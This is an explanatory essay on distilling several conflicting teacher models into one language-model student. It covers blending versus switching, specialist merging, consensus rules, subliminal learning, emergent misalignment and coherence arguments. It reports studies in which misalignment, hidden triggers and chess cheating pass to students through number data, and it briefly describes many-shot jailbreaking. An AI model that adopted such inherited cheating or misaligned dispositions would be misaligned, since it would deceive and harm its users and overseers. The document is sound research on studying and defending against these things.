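odds of Teacher 1 = starting odds × evidence from the prompt × evidence from the history

A single random action can outweigh a moderately strong cue in the prompt. Suppose a prompt's wording favours Teacher 1 by three to one in the x-and-y example. The student then takes x first with probability 0.7. If it takes y instead, the odds become three to one in favour of Teacher 2, and the probability that it takes x next falls to 0.3.

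The student can learn to use any feature of a prompt that predicted the teacher during training as a cue for which teacher to imitate, even a feature that shouldn't matter. If the cautious teacher's prompts were mostly formal and the permissive teacher's mostly casual, the student may learn to be cautious with people who write formally. When subject and tone predict the teacher equally well, the training loss doesn't favor relying on subject over tone.

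The student's behaviour is harder to predict on inputs that fall between the teachers' areas. Asked for the program that allocates a scarce organ, the student might treat the request as code and follow the code teacher throughout. It might also write the program as the code teacher would and add the safety teacher's warning at the end, or mix the two teachers' preferences at each token. It could also do something that neither teacher would do. Even if the student had learned a smooth estimate of which teacher applies, its behaviour might change abruptly with the wording of the request. If the log-odds change steadily as the wording changes, the student's behaviour follows an S-shaped curve like Llama's, and a small edit near the middle can change the answer.

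Developers can reduce this uncertainty by including mixed prompts in training. Sun and colleagues used prompts that combined two of their three subjects, so no single subject label was correct. On prompts combining mathematics with formatting instructions, their method gave the mathematics teacher 51% of the weight, the instruction-following teacher 38% and the code teacher 11%. Keeping each teacher's weight fixed throughout a response lowered the student's average score by 0.92 points when the training data included mixed prompts, but by only 0.05 when every prompt had a single subject. Changing the weights within a response can therefore help when teachers have different skills. However, the benchmarks tested the three subjects separately, so they provide little evidence about how the student handles a request on which its teachers' goals conflict.

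### How to tell a switching student from a blending one

A single answer can't distinguish blending from switching, since both students in the x-and-y example take x first half the time. An experimenter has to collect several choices from each conversation. Aswadi and colleagues have a model generate many long sequences from an empty prompt, then measure how often each outcome occurs in each sequence. In the example, this method would give one cluster of frequencies near 0.5 for a blending student and two clusters, near 0.1 and 0.9, for a switching one. Ten choices per conversation would often be enough, since at least eight would be the same in 93% of the switching student's conversations, compared with 11% of the blending student's. If the teachers took x with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, separating the clusters clearly would take about 400 choices per conversation.

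A more direct test is to replace the student's history, as Sinha and colleagues did, with choices written by one teacher, and then ask a new question on which the teachers disagree. The question should be about a different subject, so that the student can't answer it by repeating an earlier choice. Suppose Teacher 1 prefers tea to coffee and trains to buses, and Teacher 2 has the opposite preferences. If a history of choosing tea makes the student more likely to choose trains, it has probably linked the two preferences to one teacher, since simple repetition wouldn't change its answer about trains.

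The same test needs a comparison group of students distilled from each teacher alone, because Llama also adopted personas from examples without such distillation. That group would show how much of the effect is ordinary imitation of the context. To test for visible cues, the experimenter can keep the history empty and change only the subject, tone or format of the question.

### When is switching a defect?

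Switching between teachers is reasonable when the cue that triggers it is relevant to the choice. A student that follows a cautious teacher on questions about drug doses and a more relaxed one on questions about fiction may be acting on a single preference for avoiding harm. Switching based on the history can also be reasonable if the history shows what the user wants. Within a long task, following one teacher throughout is often better than blending, because combining parts of two different plans may accomplish nothing.

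Switching is harder to defend when the cue is irrelevant. If a randomly sampled first word decides whether an assistant puts privacy or convenience first, two users with the same request get different treatment for no reason. The student may still have preference coherence within each conversation, but it lacks unity across conversations. Switching is worse when the teachers differed in what they knew, because the student may then become confident in a guess it made at random.

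Users also have some control over which teacher the student follows, because the student is sensitive to the conversation history. Bigelow and colleagues connect their results to many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills a prompt with examples of harmful answers until the model continues the pattern. If one of the student's teachers complied with harmful requests, a history in that teacher's style might lead the student to comply too, even if it nearly always refuses at the start of a conversation.

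## What happened when conflicting teachers were distilled into one language model?

Several AI developers now train a set of specialist models and merge them into one by on-policy distillation. They usually begin with a general model and use reinforcement learning to turn copies of it into specialists, for example in mathematics or programming. The general model then becomes the student, and each specialist supervises the prompts in its own subject. A common score for each token the student writes is

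r_t = log P_teacher(token) − log P_student(token)

Training makes a token more likely when its score is positive and less likely when it is negative.

*The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares how developers use this method. MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4 combine specialists in different subjects. GLM-5 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 use earlier versions of the same model as teachers, which restores abilities that later training had weakened. According to *Open-MOPD*, DeepSeek-V4 has more than ten teachers, and Kimi K3 has nine, which differ in subject and reasoning effort.

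With routing by subject, two teachers seldom score the same answer, but a habit learned from one can still carry over into another's subject.

### Students that settle on one way of reasoning

Men and colleagues studied this with a language model of 100 million parameters, which they trained from scratch to control everything it learned. Its tasks came from three crafting environments: fantasy alchemy, livestock farming and electronic assembly. In each task, the model had to make a target item by combining the right materials from an inventory that also contained useless ones. The recipes weren't in the prompt, so the model had to recall them from training. Short tasks took one to five steps, medium tasks six to eight, and long tasks nine or more. Each environment had its own teacher, which solved every task there and none in the other two.

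Before acting, the model writes out its reasoning using a template, which fixes the order and wording of steps such as naming the goal, recalling a recipe and finding the ingredients. The template does not supply the recipes. The student's earlier training mixed four sound templates with four poor ones that jumped to wrong actions. The researchers then distilled the alchemy, farming and electronics teachers into the student, one after another.

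In the first experiments, the sound templates worked in every environment where the student had learned them. Distilling from the alchemy teacher alone raised one student's success on medium farming tasks from 34.92% to 52.58%, although this teacher could not complete any farming tasks itself. The student's preference for sound templates carried over from alchemy to farming, but the teacher could not make the student use a template in farming that was absent from the student's earlier farming data.

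By the end of training, another student used the same template for every task in all three environments. Each teacher had learned three templates, so the student was more uniform than its teachers. Men and colleagues attribute this to the student-to-teacher divergence, which penalizes the student only slightly for dropping some of the teacher's habits. Sampling at a temperature of 0.4 during the test may also have exaggerated the uniformity.

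Later experiments added traps. In the student's earlier training, one template led to wrong actions in alchemy, a second in farming and a third in electronics, even though the reasoning before the action was correct. Only the fourth template was safe everywhere. One student learned this shared template before distillation and another did not. The table gives the percentage of short tasks that each completed:

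| Stage | Shared template: alchemy | Farming | Electronics | No shared template: alchemy | Farming | Electronics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 54.77 | 49.53 | 55.31 | 48.52 | 46.09 | 51.48 |
| After alchemy teacher | 95.23 | 64.61 | 35.47 | 94.14 | 72.50 | 18.98 |
| After farming teacher | 93.75 | 88.28 | 19.14 | 90.00 | 84.69 | 18.59 |
| After electronics teacher | 91.88 | 88.98 | 89.77 | 15.62 | 83.83 | 87.58 |

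The first student ended up using the shared template for every task and did well in all three environments. The second student also ended up with a single template everywhere, but in the last stage its success rate fell from 90.00% to 15.62% on short alchemy tasks and from 55.55% to zero on medium ones.

Both students became uniform across environments, which harmed the second. Without the shared template, every remaining sound template had a trap in one environment, so a student that used only one of them had to fail somewhere. The scores fit this explanation, since the second student failed at electronics after learning from the farming teacher and at alchemy after learning from the electronics teacher. It could have avoided every trap by using one template for alchemy and farming and another for electronics, but training didn't produce this switching.

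The order of training makes this result harder to interpret. The last stage did not use the alchemy teacher, so some of the loss could be ordinary forgetting. Forgetting alone does not explain it, since the student with the shared template had its teachers in the same order and kept its alchemy skills. But Men and colleagues did not test a student trained on batches that each mix prompts from all three environments, which would encourage it to learn to switch between them.

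The order in which a student learns from its teachers can greatly affect its performance, even without deliberate sabotage. In *Composing What Each Teacher Learned*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) distilled a mathematics teacher and a teacher for science and instruction-following into one student. The student averaged 34.61% on five benchmarks when the mathematics teacher came first and 24.11% when it came last. Mixing the subjects throughout training gave 25.67%.

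The templates are also ways of reasoning rather than goals. All three teachers had learned to make the requested item, and the traps were in the student's own earlier training. The experiment shows that distillation can impose one habit across contexts where different habits would work better, but it leaves open whether distillation would do the same to conflicting preferences.

Another experiment by Men and colleagues is closer to a disagreement about beliefs. Two teachers knew different but equally valid recipes for the same items. For example, one made wool from a lamb and the other from cotton seed. Both teachers solved every alchemy task. A student that already knew one teacher's recipes improved from 12.97% to 42.19% on medium alchemy tasks when it learned from that teacher, but fell to 6.09% when it learned from the other.

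That student improved at first, as it picked up better templates, and then got worse. The teacher gave low scores to steps that were valid under the student's own recipes. This damaged the student's knowledge of those recipes, but the updates were too small to teach it the new ones. The student became incompetent at these tasks, though neither teacher was. This incompetence is a new property in a weak sense, since it reflects a failure to copy rather than a new preference.

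### How often the teachers disagree

*Open-MOPD* covers a more realistic case, with a three-billion-parameter student and teachers for mathematics, code and instruction-following. All three teachers started from the same model as the student. That model averaged 25.67 points across the three subjects, and the teachers averaged 32.35 when each was tested on its own subject. Three students, each trained by one teacher, averaged 31.55. A single student trained by all three teachers averaged only 28.05, which closed 35.6% of the gap between the starting model and the teachers.

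The teachers rarely disagreed much about the student's tokens. The gap between the highest and lowest log-probability averaged 0.126 nats, so the most favourable teacher typically gave a token about 1.13 times the probability that the least favourable one did. The gap exceeded the researchers' threshold of one nat for only 0.62% of tokens overall, 3.9% on instruction-following prompts and 0.31% on mathematics. A few gaps were enormous, and the largest was 30.58 nats, a probability ratio of about 19 trillion.

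The researchers then left the most disputed 1%, 5% or 20% of tokens out of training, which lowered the student's score by 0.52, 0.73 and 0.75 points respectively. They also tried geometric pooling of the three teachers on tokens where the difference was at most one nat, and used the subject's own teacher for the rest. This lowered the score by 0.83 points.

Disagreement was rare, and removing it didn't help. Leaving out the most disputed 1% of tokens reduced the student's gain from distillation by about a fifth, and leaving out another 19% reduced it only a little more. If these differences aren't noise, much of what the student learned from each specialist came from the most disputed tokens.

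Training on a few tokens can also produce most of the gain when there is only one teacher. Lin, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, rewarded a student only for tokens that its mathematics teacher considered more than about 2.2 times as probable as the student did. These made up less than 1.5% of all tokens. The student averaged 64.5% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 64.1% after ordinary distillation and 42.0% before training. This experiment measured disagreement between teacher and student, not between teachers, but it suggests that a disagreement between teachers could matter even if it affects few tokens.

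### Unequal influence

The larger problem in *Open-MOPD* was the teachers' very unequal influence. Instruction-following supplied 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens, because its answers averaged 409 tokens, compared with about 10,500 for mathematics and code. Since every token counted equally, the student learned almost entirely from the mathematics and code teachers.

The researchers made three corrections:

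- They weighted the tokens so that each subject made up a third of the total. An instruction-following token then counted 32.7 times as much as before, and the student's score rose by 1.17 points.
- They shifted weight during training towards subjects in which the student was still far from its teacher. When they tried the opposite rule, the weights ran out of control and training collapsed at step 74.
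- They recalculated the student's probabilities before each update, because the scores go out of date when several updates use the same batch of answers.

With all three corrections, the student reached 31.24 points, or 83.4% of the possible improvement. Part of the rise from 35.6% came from generating larger batches of answers in the final version and making four updates from each. This change alone brought the uncorrected method to 29.28 points, or about 54%, so the three corrections account for roughly 60% of the rise.

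If the teachers differed in values, the same imbalance would determine whose values the student learned. A teacher that refuses requests in one sentence could have far less influence than one that answers at length, even if the developer gave both the same number of prompts.

### Updates that pull in opposite directions

*Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* found a case in which conflict seems to matter much more. The researchers distilled mathematics, code and medicine teachers into a four-billion-parameter student, first one at a time and then in combination. Average accuracy in each subject was:

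| Teachers | Mathematics | Code | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 15.37 | 52.97 | 41.01 |
| One, in that subject | 44.27 | 60.91 | 47.90 |
| Mathematics and code | 46.12 | 61.24 | – |
| Mathematics and medicine | 45.97 | – | 39.45 |
| Code and medicine | – | 60.53 | 40.75 |
| All three | 46.98 | 61.26 | 41.03 |

Distilling the mathematics and code teachers together gave slightly better results in each subject than distilling either teacher alone. Combining either one with the medical teacher eliminated all the gains the medical teacher had produced, while mathematics and code lost little or nothing.

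To look for the cause, the researchers had two teachers score the same answers and checked whether the resulting gradients pointed in opposing directions. They then sorted batches of answers by how much the teachers disagreed about individual tokens. For mathematics answers, the share of batches with opposing gradients rose from 24% in the fifth with the least disagreement to 40% in the fifth with the most. For medical answers, it rose from 46% to 76%.

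Differences between the two experiments could explain why this result appears to contradict *Open-MOPD*. *Open-MOPD* measured disagreement about tokens and inferred that conflict was not the main problem. The medical results show that gradients can oppose each other even where the teachers disagree least about tokens, so low disagreement doesn't rule out conflicting updates. Another of *Open-MOPD*'s tests supports its conclusion better. Adding the three teachers' weight changes together, without distillation, recovered 71.7% of the possible improvement, which would be surprising if those changes strongly opposed one another.

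The teachers' origins may matter too. All of *Open-MOPD*'s teachers were trained from the same starting model as the student, but the medical teacher came from a different, larger model. It may have disagreed with the others because of habits it had before its medical training. Xu and colleagues measured the influence of such inherited habits using a mathematics teacher that came from a larger model than the student. At each token, they separated what the teacher had inherited from what its specialist training had changed. The pull towards the inherited habits was about twice as strong as the pull towards the new skill.

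*Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* also tested *Open-MOPD*'s corrections, with mixed results. With code and medicine teachers, the corrections raised the four-billion-parameter student's medical accuracy to about 47.3%, almost as high as with the medical teacher alone. But with all three teachers, its medical accuracy was 38.83%, lower than before training. The corrections also failed for a smaller student with code and medicine teachers.

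The two findings are therefore compatible. Unequal influence explains much of the loss among closely related teachers and some of it among unrelated ones, but teachers with equal influence can still pull the student's weights in opposite directions. Repeating the experiment with a medical specialist trained from the student's own starting model could show whether the subject or the teacher's origin caused the trouble.

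### Whose behaviour wins

Newer methods try to settle conflicts during training, and each has its own way of deciding which behaviour the student keeps.

In *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision*, the subject's teacher stays in charge and the other teachers adjust its influence. Let a be the log-probability that the subject's teacher gives a token, minus the log-probability from the untrained student, and let b be the same difference for another teacher. Their agreement is

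s = tanh(a/τ) × tanh(b/τ)

where τ is a scaling constant. The value is positive if both teachers want to change the token's probability in the same direction and negative if they want opposite changes. Training multiplies the weight of the subject teacher's correction by 1 + ρs, within set limits, where ρ controls the strength of the adjustment. A second step removes part of any update that would move the student away from the other teacher, while keeping a minimum share of the update's size. In the pairing with mathematics, this brought medical accuracy to 48.23% and mathematics to 47.60%, slightly better than either teacher achieved alone. The method favours what the teachers have in common, so a behaviour that only one teacher has would get less support if the others opposed it.

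Lin and colleagues let the other teachers block updates from the subject's teacher. If all teachers would make a token more likely, or all would make it less likely, the student moves that way. If they disagree, the student follows the subject's teacher unless another teacher strongly favours the opposite change, in which case the student isn't updated on that token. With the threshold for blocking set at 0.8 nats, accuracy on one programming benchmark was 32.9%, compared with 27.9% under ordinary routing. When any disagreement blocked the update, accuracy was only 28.2%, and the share of tokens with no update eventually passed 90%. A rule this strict mostly preserves the student's existing behaviour, which may not match what any teacher favours.

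Xu and colleagues try to remove the inherited habits. They subtract each teacher's own starting model from the teacher and add only the difference to the student's starting model:

z_target = z_student + Σ_i (z_teacher,i − z_base,i)

In the formula, z is a model's logits. The student keeps its original preferences where the teachers' training changed nothing. The formula adds the teachers' changes instead of averaging them, so a change that two teachers share counts twice. With three teachers, this method scored 33.50% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 29.39% when the target included the inherited habits. With two teachers, the methods scored about the same.

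The clearest case of teachers that output opposite actions comes from video games. In *Conflict-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation in Aligned Action Spaces for Cross-Game Generalization*, Yi, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined game-playing teachers into one model that takes the screen as input and chooses among a few commands. The player must steer towards platforms to land on them in one game, but away from similar-looking blocks in another. The researchers tested the combined model on games it had never played.

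The method trains a specialist on each game and tests how well it predicts the correct actions in all the games. Teachers whose specialists predict well get more weight. In one test, a teacher for a jumping game got a weight of 1.69 and a teacher for a block-stacking game got 0.31. Before learning from the teachers' corrections, the student succeeded in 11 of 30 attempts at a new jumping game. After learning with these weights it succeeded in 26, and with equal weights it succeeded in 7. With so few attempts, the drop from 11 to 7 could be chance, but the rise to 26 is far too large for that. The specialist for the first jumping game succeeded in only 14, so the less compatible teacher's game still seems to have helped.

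In a second test with three teachers, equal weights raised the number of successes from 2 to 8, and the compatibility weights raised it to 24. So equal weighting is not always harmful, even when teachers conflict. A teacher also gets a higher compatibility score if it is easy to imitate in its own game, so the score doesn't measure agreement alone. If a developer used such a score for teachers with different values, a teacher with unusual values would lose influence whether or not its values were better.

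## Does a trait held by only one teacher survive in the student?

Ordinary pooling dilutes a trait that only one teacher has but doesn't remove it, even with more teachers. Suppose one of n teachers makes a token 1 + δ times as likely as the base model does, and the others leave its probability unchanged. The token is then 1 + δ/n times as likely under arithmetic pooling and at least (1 + δ)^(1/n) times as likely under geometric pooling. If one teacher in ten makes a token four times as likely, it is still 1.3 times as likely under arithmetic pooling and at least about 1.15 times as likely under geometric pooling.

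A strong trait easily survives pooling. Suppose one teacher starts 95% of its replies with "Eagle:" and the other behaves like the base model, which starts 0.1% of its replies that way. Arithmetic pooling gives "Eagle:" a probability of about 48%, and geometric pooling gives it about 12%. Ordinary replies can start with many different words, so "Eagle:" may well be the most probable opening under arithmetic pooling. A student sampled at a temperature near zero would then use it every time.

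### Rules that require agreement

Narang and colleagues designed a method that lets one teacher block another's trait:

1. They train a separate teacher on each dataset, always starting from the same base model.
2. The teachers together write a new response to every training prompt. At each token, all of them receive the same text so far, and a consensus rule combines their probabilities.
3. A fresh copy of the base model learns from these responses.

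Under the minimum rule, a token's score is the lowest probability that any teacher gives it:

s(v) = min_i P_i(v)

Dividing each score by the total turns the scores into probabilities. In the example, "Eagle:" scores 0.001, and ordinary openings score only 0.05 because the teacher with the trait rarely uses them. "Eagle:" therefore gets a probability of about 2%, which is far below 95% but still about 20 times the base rate.

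The base-relative rule looks at how each teacher changed the base model's probability, P_0(v):

- If every teacher raised it, the score is P_0(v) plus the smallest rise.
- If every teacher lowered it, the score is P_0(v) minus the smallest fall.
- In all other cases, the score is P_0(v).

The scores are again divided by their total. "Eagle:" returns to 0.1% because only one teacher changed it. This rule falls back on the base model wherever the teachers disagree about the direction of a change, so it removes a bad trait only if the base model lacks that trait.

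### Comparing the composite with its student

To test the minimum rule, Narang and colleagues trained two teachers from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Both learned to end every reply with a line starting "Joke:". One also learned to start its replies with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". The composite ended 305 of 320 replies with the joke line and never used either prefix. A student trained on 2,000 of the composite's replies used the joke line in 301 of 320 replies and never used either prefix. Zero uses in 320 replies is compatible with a true rate of prefix use of up to about 1%.

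This direct comparison separates the effect of the combining rule from the effect of distillation. The rule determined which traits to keep before the student's training began, and distillation preserved that result, keeping the jokes and leaving out the prefixes.

Even a trait that all the teachers share can disappear if they express it in different words. When one teacher learned to write "Joke:" and the other "Humor:", the minimum composite used either marker in only 5 of 128 replies. The researchers then let continuations with similar meanings support each other before applying the minimum rule, which raised the count to 111. Three students trained on the resulting text each reached 110.

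The student doesn't always match the composite this closely. In a separate test, five teachers learned from harmful medical advice and one from sound advice, and all six learned to add jokes. The base-relative composite added a joke to 251 of 320 medical replies and gave 5 bad answers, while its student added a joke to 203 and gave 12 bad answers. The rise in bad answers could be chance, but the drop in jokes is too large for that. Distillation may not be the only cause, because the two evaluations did not use fully matched versions of the models and the judge.

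### When several teachers share a bad trait

Another experiment used four teachers trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to classify what people wanted from a voice assistant. One, two or three of them also trained on harmful medical answers, and the rest on sound answers to the same questions. When tested alone, the teachers with harmful training gave 39 to 46 bad answers out of 80, and the others gave 2 to 5.

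The table shows the number of bad medical answers out of 80 for each way of combining them:

| Method | One bad teacher | Two bad teachers | Three bad teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on pooled data | 17 | 19 | 34 |
| Average of the teachers' weight changes | 5 | 19 | 29 |
| Minimum rule | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| Base-relative rule | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Student of the base-relative composite | 4 | 3 | 2 |
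| Three votes of four required | 1 | 13 | 36 |

Every method in the table kept the shared skill, classifying between 85% and 88% of the voice requests correctly, compared with 65.8% for the base model. The methods differed greatly in how much bad advice they let through. Under the base-relative rule, any one teacher can block a change, so a single sound teacher could block three bad ones. Falling back on the base model was safe here because it gave only one bad answer.

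The last row shows the limits of voting. Its quorum rule scores each token by the third-highest of the four teachers' probabilities, so three teachers are enough to support a token. The rule is useful when one teacher lacks a good trait. In another test, only three of four teachers had learned to add jokes. The minimum composite added no jokes in 128 replies, the quorum composite added 104, and its student added 115.

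However, a quorum also keeps harmful traits if enough teachers share them. With three bad teachers, harmful advice had enough votes, and bad answers rose to 36. With two, they reached 13. Neither side then had three votes, so harmful and harmless wording could both get low scores, and dividing by the total left some of each.

These counts come from only 16 medical questions, each asked five times. The bad teachers also learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds. Teachers from unrelated sources might agree less often on the wording of bad advice.

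### Subliminal learning

A trait can also pass to a student through unrelated text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it write number sequences. After filtering out anything except numbers and basic punctuation, they trained a copy of the same model on 10,000 of the responses, without the owl instruction. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

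Harmful behaviour passed on in the same way. The teacher was a version of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned, meaning it behaved in harmful ways its developers did not intend. The researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining numbers still gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions almost 10% of the time, compared with 0% before training. A student trained instead on correct solutions to school mathematics problems, filtered for signs of misalignment, gave such answers about 8% of the time.

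Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem about a teacher and student that start from the same weights. Let Δ be a small change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J describe how the outputs on the distillation data respond to changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is the transpose of J, and

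Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the data are about. If the student copies the average of two such teachers, with changes Δ_1 and Δ_2, it moves in the direction JᵀJ(Δ_1 + Δ_2)/2. When the two changes affect the outputs in unrelated ways, the pull towards each is half as strong as it would be with that teacher alone. Averaging weakens a hidden trait but doesn't remove it, much as it does with a visible trait.

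The theorem covers only one small step. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) found that the pull in a small digit-recognition network was weak but stayed positive throughout training and helped the student acquire the trait. In language models, some traits seem to pass from teacher to student as a single shift in internal activity. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that removing one direction of activity from a teacher while it generated data left the student with almost none of the trait.

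### How closely related must the models be?

Subliminal learning through numbers is strongest between models with the same starting weights. In experiments by Cloud and colleagues, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share starting weights, passed preferences to each other, but other pairs of different models did not do so reliably. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used a million number sequences from a Qwen model prompted to love cats. A student from the same model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a student from Meta's Llama family named them in only a few percent.

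However, transfer does not strictly require the teacher and student to have the same starting weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) detected it between small models with different starting weights, training data and architectures. Within the Pythia family, among students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, but only 0.8 points when both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed.

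On-policy distillation may weaken this protection. Tang and colleagues found that, in this setting, transfer was not consistently stronger when the teacher and student came from the same model. The student's text never mentioned the animal, but the teacher's probabilities covered every possible next token, including animal names. When training used only the teacher's ten most probable tokens, leaving animal names out of the loss sharply reduced the transfer.

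Misalignment can pass through on-policy distillation too. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that it transferred more strongly this way than through training on the teacher's text. The choice of data affected how much misalignment the student inherited, and the teacher determined which kinds of tasks it appeared in most. This matters for the specialist teachers described earlier, many of which come from the same model as their student.

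A consensus rule can help here as well. Narang and colleagues trained two teachers on jokes and on number sequences that carried a hidden preference, for pandas in one case and eagles in the other. They combined them with the base-relative rule:

| Model | Names pandas | Names eagles | Adds a joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.6% | 19.8% | – |
| Composite | 4.3% | 21.4% | 88.3% |
| Student | 5.2% | 19.6% | 86.2% |

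The student stayed close to the base model in its preference for both animals, although it shared its starting weights with both teachers. The teachers had different hidden preferences, so neither preference was present in both. If both teachers had learned to prefer pandas, nothing in the rule would have removed that preference.

### What checking the training text can miss

Because of subliminal learning, a developer can read everything a composite wrote for distillation, find nothing wrong and still pass on a harmful trait to the student. At least one teacher already has the trait, though, so testing each teacher on subjects outside the distillation data could reveal it.

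Tests of a student can miss a trait that appears only in situations they don't cover. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained only on the teachers' probabilities for number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and never for prompts with male names. In another experiment, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

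*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to find a hidden trait without knowing in advance what to look for, and reports success on seven new tasks. Another precaution is to start the student from random weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers trained a model to suppress an ability, then distilled that model into a student that started from random weights. The student kept the suppression and relearned the ability much more slowly than the original model did. But such a student also has to learn everything else from its teachers.

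### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow task can also produce broad behaviour that the training text doesn't contain. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers, including claims that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, up from 0%. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

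Training on the same code did not have a similar effect when the prompts asked for insecure code, for example for teaching. This suggests one way a student could become worse than all its teachers. Suppose a harmless teacher writes insecure code because its instructions ask for it, and the developer trains the student on the code without the instructions. The student then learns to give people insecure code without being asked, and might become misaligned more broadly. No one seems to have tested this with a panel of teachers.

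Good examples from other teachers may prevent this. Betley and colleagues cite an experiment in which at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before emergent misalignment appeared. That threshold may not apply to other kinds of data. In the medical experiment by Narang and colleagues, sometimes only a quarter of the teachers were bad, yet the models made by pooling data or averaging weight changes gave 12 to 34 misaligned answers to 320 general questions, some of them about health. The base-relative composites gave 3 to 5, and their students gave 3 to 6.

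Inspecting the training code could reveal its security flaws but not how far their influence would spread, so the student itself needs testing on other subjects. Askin and colleagues found that emergent misalignment spreads more readily to the same kind of task in a new subject than to a new kind of task in the same subject. If the flawed data consisted of medical advice, testing the student on financial advice would therefore be more likely to reveal misalignment than testing it on summaries of medical texts. The format of the questions matters too, since Betley and colleagues saw more misaligned answers when they asked for replies in the form of code. They also produced models that were misaligned only when a prompt contained a particular trigger.

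Emergent misalignment is good evidence that imitation can create new dispositions, but weaker evidence that it creates a unified agent. The misaligned models still usually refused openly harmful requests, and Betley and colleagues describe their harmful behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal.

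## Do coherence arguments predict that the student will unify its preferences?

A newly distilled student may have scattered preferences but become more unified later if something penalises its inconsistencies. Many writers on AI safety have argued that capable agents face such a penalty. In their coherence arguments, they start with agents that do badly by their own standards, like the student that paid three cents to end up where it started, and conclude that a capable agent will act on a single utility function.

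### The argument and its premises

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the usual argument before criticising it:

1. Unless an agent's behaviour fits the maximisation of expected utility, the agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
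3. The behaviour of such agents will therefore fit the maximisation of expected utility.

*Coherence theorems*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, illustrates the first premise with a preference cycle that a money pump could exploit.

An agent can lack a utility function even if its preferences contain no cycles. According to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, an agent's preferences between gambles fit an expected utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, never reverses the agent's preference between them. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that any chance of them, however small, would decide the agent's preference. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson defends the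 axioms with money pumps and considers the arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence compelling.

Completeness matters most for a student of disagreeing teachers. If one teacher prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, the teachers may have no joint preference between them, even though neither teacher's preferences are cyclic.

### A committee in which every member has a veto

In his 2019 post *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth argued that a system can lack a utility function without being exploitable. His main example was a market of traders who each maximise their own utility. He also argued that any unexploitable system with incomplete preferences behaves like a committee of utility maximisers. He reversed his position in 2023, and he and David Lorell used a story about pizza to explain why in *Why Not Subagents?*.

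John and David share one pizza. They receive three offers to swap it for another with a randomly chosen topping, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. The table gives their utilities. The last two columns show how often they end up with each topping if they start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be for any of the five.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility | Final pizza with vetoes | Final pizza with contract |
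|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 23.2% | 28.0% |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 48.8% | 48.8% |

This committee can't be money-pumped, because every swap it accepts makes both members better off, so no series of swaps can lead back to the start. But no utility function fits its choices. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes the reverse. They also block swaps in both directions between anchovy and pepperoni. If a lack of preference meant equal utility, all three toppings would have the same utility, but both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

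### The contract

Because of the vetoes, the committee sometimes keeps a mushroom pizza when it could have reached pepperoni by way of anchovy. John and David could avoid this by signing a contract before the offers arrive. John gives up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. The committee then has a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

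This could be a bad deal for David if offers of pepperoni were much more common than offers of anchovy, because he would lose many anchovy pizzas. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract random. With suitable probabilities, the members gain as much anchovy as they lose, and the only overall change is that some mushroom pizzas become pepperoni. In the example, John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability 7/9. The chance of mushroom falls by 4.8 percentage points and the chance of pepperoni rises by the same amount, so each man gains 0.048 units of utility on average.

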